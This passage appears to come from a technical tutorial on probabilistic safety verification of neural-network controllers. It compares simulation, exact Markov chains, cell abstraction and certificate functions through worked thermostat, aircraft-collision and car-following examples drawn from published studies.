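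The running time of the exact method depends on the number of states and hardly at all on the size of the network. In one test, an agent had to avoid two moving obstacles on a grid, and the probability of a collision within 100 steps was 0.84. The computation took 1,325 seconds, nearly all of it spent building the chain of 15,625 states. Simulation with a guaranteed half-width of 0.01 would need 9,701 runs and up to 970,000 network calls, whereas the exact method needs only one call per state, so there is little reason to accept a sampling error on a model of this size.

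Building the chain from only the most probable action in each state took 1.5 seconds, but that chain describes a different policy from the one that samples its actions. In a wall-climbing game, it gave a collision probability of 0, while the sampling policy collides with probability 1. That property has no deadline, so the probability of 1 may only mean that an unlikely bad action eventually happens. The method also requires discrete states and actions, and a policy without memory.

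### Dividing the states into cells

For a continuous quantity such as temperature, a program can divide the range into cells and calculate a limit that holds for every value in a cell. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, do this in four steps:

1. A verification tool finds every action that the network could choose somewhere in the cell.
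2. For each action and each possible disturbance, the program finds all the cells that the system could enter next.
3. It assumes that the system enters the one with the highest failure probability.
4. It assumes that the network chooses the worst of its possible actions, and repeats the calculation for all cells until the values settle.

Suppose the thermostat could choose a gentle or a strong correction in some cell, and a draught comes with probability 0.1. The middle columns show the failure probabilities of the cells that the room could enter next:

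| Correction | No draught | Draught | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 0.01 or 0.03 | 0.10 or 0.20 | 0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.047 |
| Strong | 0.01 or 0.02 | 0.05 or 0.10 | 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.028 |

The cell's bound is 0.047, even if no single temperature in it combines the gentle correction with the worst next cell in both cases. The calculations for neighbouring cells then use this bound, so the excess builds up over the horizon. Splitting the cell reduces the excess, because a smaller cell allows fewer actions and fewer next cells.

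Katz and colleagues tested networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. The networks imitate a table computed from a model and didn't learn by trial and error. The failure is a near mid-air collision, with the aircraft within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. A countdown to the loss of horizontal separation starts at 40 seconds and falls by one at each step, so the horizon is 40 steps. With the other aircraft's vertical speed fixed, the limit for the worst starting state fell sharply as the program split more cells:

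| Cells | Time | Upper limit on collision probability |
|---|---|---|
| 340,000 | 157 s | 1.0 |
| 2.3 million | 565 s | 0.372 |
| 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 0.0305 |
| 12 million | 6,336 s | 0.0268 |

The program split cells mainly where the possible next cells had very different failure probabilities. A uniform grid at the smallest cell size would have needed 236 million cells. With the other aircraft's speed free to vary, the calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores and gave a bound of 0.0605. These networks have only four numerical inputs. In the worst case, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method won't scale to a controller that works from camera images.

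When the policy chooses its actions at random, the program also needs bounds on the action probabilities. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) gives each transition a range of probabilities, such as 0.4 to 0.6, and calculates with the worst values in the range. It extends the method in their *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which was for policies that always choose the same action in a given state. In tests on policies trained by reinforcement learning, the 2022 method could typically handle horizons of only 6 to 20 steps within a three-hour time limit.

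The shape of the cells greatly affected the bound. For a bouncing ball that the controller has to keep moving for 20 steps, rectangular cells gave an upper limit of 0.63 on the failure probability, while octagonal cells gave 0 in about the same computation time. The policy therefore never fails within 20 steps, and the 0.63 came entirely from the approximation.

For a car following another over seven steps, the upper bounds on the probability of a crash ranged from 0.031 to 0.62, depending on the cells. We can infer little about longer drives from even the lowest bound. The starting states include a car 3 metres behind the one in front and 4 metres per second faster. It can slow by only 1 metre per second each second, so it would need to close 8 metres before matching speeds, and it will crash under any policy. The bound of 0.031 can hold only because the seven steps end before the crash.

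### Certificate functions

A certificate function gives each state a number that works like a risk score. For an always property, suppose the score is at least 0 everywhere, is at least 1 outside the band, and rises by at most c per step on average. Then the probability of leaving the band within T steps is at most the starting score plus cT.

For the thermostat, we can use a score of 0 in zone C, 0.011 in E and 1 in O. From C, the average next score is 0.1 × 0.011 = 0.0011. From E, it is 0.19 × 0.011 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.0121. The score therefore rises by at most 0.0011 per step on average from either zone, so a room that starts in C has an average score of at most 0.055 after 50 steps. Every run that has left the band has a score of 1, so at most 5.5% of runs have left. The satisfaction probability is therefore at least 0.945, just below the exact 0.948.

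Checking this certificate takes two short calculations, however long the horizon, but the bound loosens as the horizon grows. For 500 steps the bound is 0.45, compared with the exact value of 0.577, and for 1,000 steps it is useless.

For an eventually property, the score can be 1 outside the band and 0 inside it. In the cold room, the average score is multiplied by 0.8 at each step, so the probability of missing a ten-step deadline is at most 0.8¹⁰, or 0.107, and in this case the bound equals the exact probability.

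Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced a certificate for reaching a target without first entering an unsafe region. To show that this happens with probability at least ρ, the score has to satisfy three conditions:

- It is at most 1 in every starting state.
- It is at least 1/(1 − ρ) in every unsafe state.
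- Until the run reaches the target or the score reaches 1/(1 − ρ), it falls by at least a fixed amount ε per step on average.

With ρ = 0.95, a run becomes unsafe only if its score rises from 1 to 20. By Ville's inequality, which also justified the confidence sequences, a score that falls on average rises that far with probability at most 0.05. The remaining runs must reach the target, because a score that is never negative can't fall forever.

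This guarantee has no deadline, but we can use ε to derive a bound for a deadline of T steps. The average number of steps before a run reaches the target or the upper limit is at most 1/ε, so the probability of reaching the target within T steps is at least ρ − 1/(εT). This bound is often weak because ε can be very small.

For continuous systems, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, start with a policy from ordinary reinforcement learning and train a second neural network to produce the score. A verifier checks the conditions at grid points and uses a limit on how steeply the functions change to cover the states in between. Any points where a condition fails go back into training, which adjusts both the score and the policy. The certified policy may therefore differ from the original, so earlier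 simulation results may no longer apply to it.

High probabilities make the score very steep. For ρ = 0.999999, it has to rise from 1 in the starting states to a million in the unsafe ones, so the grid has to be extremely fine. Badings and colleagues instead train the network on the logarithm of the score, which rises only from 0 to 13.8. They verified probabilities as high as 0.999999 for every starting state in a given set. Plain simulation would need about 3 million runs without a failure to support the same figure with 95% confidence, and the figure would apply only to the average over the starting states.

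A failed search for a certificate doesn't show that the policy is unsafe, since a better score might exist. It also gives the designer little help. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026), which deals with systems in continuous time, says that existing controllers often don't achieve high enough probabilities, so designers retrain them and try again without clear guidance on what to improve.

### Value functions as certificates

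Many reinforcement learning algorithms already estimate a value function, which gives the expected discounted return from each state. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) prove in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* that, with a suitable reward, this function also yields a certificate.

Take a thermostat that never leaves the band once it has entered, with a reward of 1 for every step in the band and γ = 0.9. The value in the band is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. In the cold room, the value v satisfies

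v = 0.9 × (0.8v + 0.2 × 10),

so v is about 6.43. Subtracting each value from 10 gives a score of 0 in the band and 3.57 in the cold room. The average score one step after a cold start is 0.8 × 3.57 = 2.86, which is lower by 0.71. The score keeps falling until the room enters the band, so it proves that the room does so with probability 1.

The theorems cover any formula of linear temporal logic, but only policies that satisfy it with probability 1 and without a deadline. They can't be used to certify that the original thermostat stays in the band for 50 steps with probability 0.948. The value function also has to come from one of two particular rewards, so a value function learned by training for comfort and low energy use generally won't work.

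Abate and colleagues tested eight formulas on a grid of 400 cells, with one policy that satisfied each formula and one that didn't. All the certificates for the satisfying policies passed the check, and all the others failed it. PRISM confirmed satisfaction probabilities of 1 for the first group and between 0.02 and 0.83 for the second. The researchers calculated the value functions exactly from a known model, so the test doesn't show how well the method works with values estimated during training. An estimated function that passes the check is still a valid certificate, but how often estimates will pass, especially for continuous systems, is an open question.

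### Computed bounds for a temperature controller

*Data-Driven Control via Conditional Mean Embeddings* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) compares computed bounds with simulation for two properties, on a problem much like the thermostat's. The first property is that the temperature stays between 19 and 22 degrees for 15 steps. The second is that it reaches the range from 20.25 to 20.75 degrees without first leaving the wider range, and this property has no deadline.

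The program computes the controller from an estimated model instead of using reinforcement learning. It takes 7,000 recorded transitions for each control setting and estimates how the temperature responds. It divides the temperatures into equal cells and allows for every set of transition probabilities within a certain distance of the estimate. For each cell, it then picks the setting with the highest worst-case probability of satisfying the property. It returns the controller with lower and upper bounds on its satisfaction probability.

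The researchers also simulated 500 runs from each starting state. These are the averages over all safe starting states for the 15-step property:

| Cells | Lower bound | Pass rate in simulation | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.064 | 0.991 | under 1 min |
| 100 | 0.300 | 0.992 | 2 min |
| 500 | 0.612 | 0.989 | 37 min |
| 1,000 | 0.712 | 0.990 | 242 min |

The average distance between the bounds fell from 0.936 to 0.288. In every row this distance is 1 minus the lower bound, so the upper bounds were practically 1 and gave no information. After four hours of computing, the lower bounds guaranteed that the controller succeeds at least 71% of the time on average, while it actually succeeded about 99% of the time.

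The gap comes from small allowances that accumulate over the steps. A lower bound of 0.712 over 15 steps corresponds to a loss of about 2.2% per step, while the simulated pass rate corresponds to a loss of about 0.07% per step. If the bound kept falling at the same rate, it would be about 0.32 after 50 steps.

Simulation gives a much narrower range for a single starting temperature. If 495 of 500 runs pass, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is 0.977 to 0.997. Even if the tester divides the allowed error among 1,000 starting temperatures, the lower end is still 0.958. But these intervals apply only to the temperatures tested, whereas the computed bound covers every temperature in each cell.

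For the second property, the paper shows the bounds only as curves and describes them as "high and tight". They are probably high and tight because a run ends as soon as it reaches the target, so the allowances have fewer steps to build up.

The computed bounds depend on a limit on the error in the estimated transitions. The paper sets this limit between 0.023 and 0.09 but doesn't explain where the values come from. Its only explicit formula is a sum in which one term alone equals 0.12 for 7,000 samples. If the true error is larger than the limit used, the lower bounds aren't guaranteed. Smaller cells wouldn't fix this, because the error comes from the data.

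### Choosing between the methods

| | Simulation | Exact chain | Cells | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | a program that produces runs | all transition probabilities | equations and noise, or data with an error limit | equations and noise |
| What limits scale | number and length of runs | number of states | number of state variables | number of state variables, steepness of the score |
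| Starting states | an average over those sampled | every state in the chain | every state in each cell | every state in a chosen set |
| Tightness | improves with more runs | exact | often loose, improves with smaller cells | depends on the score found |
| Guarantee | holds with a chosen confidence | exact for the model | certain for a known model | certain for the model |

The choice between simulation and the exact chain depends mainly on the number of states (see the first section). Cells and certificates are worth the effort when a controller has few inputs and must be safe from every starting state, or when the required failure probability is too low to check by plain simulation.

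### Errors in the model and in the bound

Errors in a model carry over to any bound computed from it. The exact chain gives the thermostat a probability of 0.9476, but the probability is 0.899 in the real house of the previous section, where the chance of leaving from the edge is twice as high. The collision limit of 0.0605 likewise depends on assumptions, including that the pilot accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time.

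The designer can allow for some of this by giving the model ranges of transition probabilities instead of single values. If the thermostat's probability of leaving from the edge is known only to be between 0.005 and 0.02, and the probability of staying at the edge changes by the opposite amount, the 50-step satisfaction probability is between 0.899 and 0.973. This range includes the real house's satisfaction probability, but only because the designer chose a wide enough range for the right transition.

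Simulation can help check the calculation of a bound. In the earlier test of the thermostat, 52 of 1,000 runs failed, which gives an interval of 3.9% to 6.8% for the failure probability. If a program reports that this probability is at most 3%, either the bound is wrong or the simulator and the program use different models. If the program reports at most 20%, the runs show that the bound is loose.

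Simulation runs that agree with a bound don't prove it. A reported upper bound of 0.05 would be wrong, since the true failure probability is 0.0524, but a tester would need over 30,000 runs for an even chance of detecting the error. A loose bound is even harder to test. The temperature controller's pass rate of 0.99 is consistent with a lower bound of 0.712, but it would also be consistent with a bound of 0.9 reported by a faulty program. If the simulator and the program use the same equations, comparing their results doesn't test whether the equations are right.

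A tester can use computed bounds to choose where to simulate. In the aircraft study, the highest bound was for a single cell, where both aircraft descend rapidly and the other one is about 660 feet below. Starts drawn uniformly from the allowed heights and vertical speeds would fall in that cell about once in 134 million runs. A tester can start 1,000 runs there to find out whether the controller has a real weakness or the bound is just loose.
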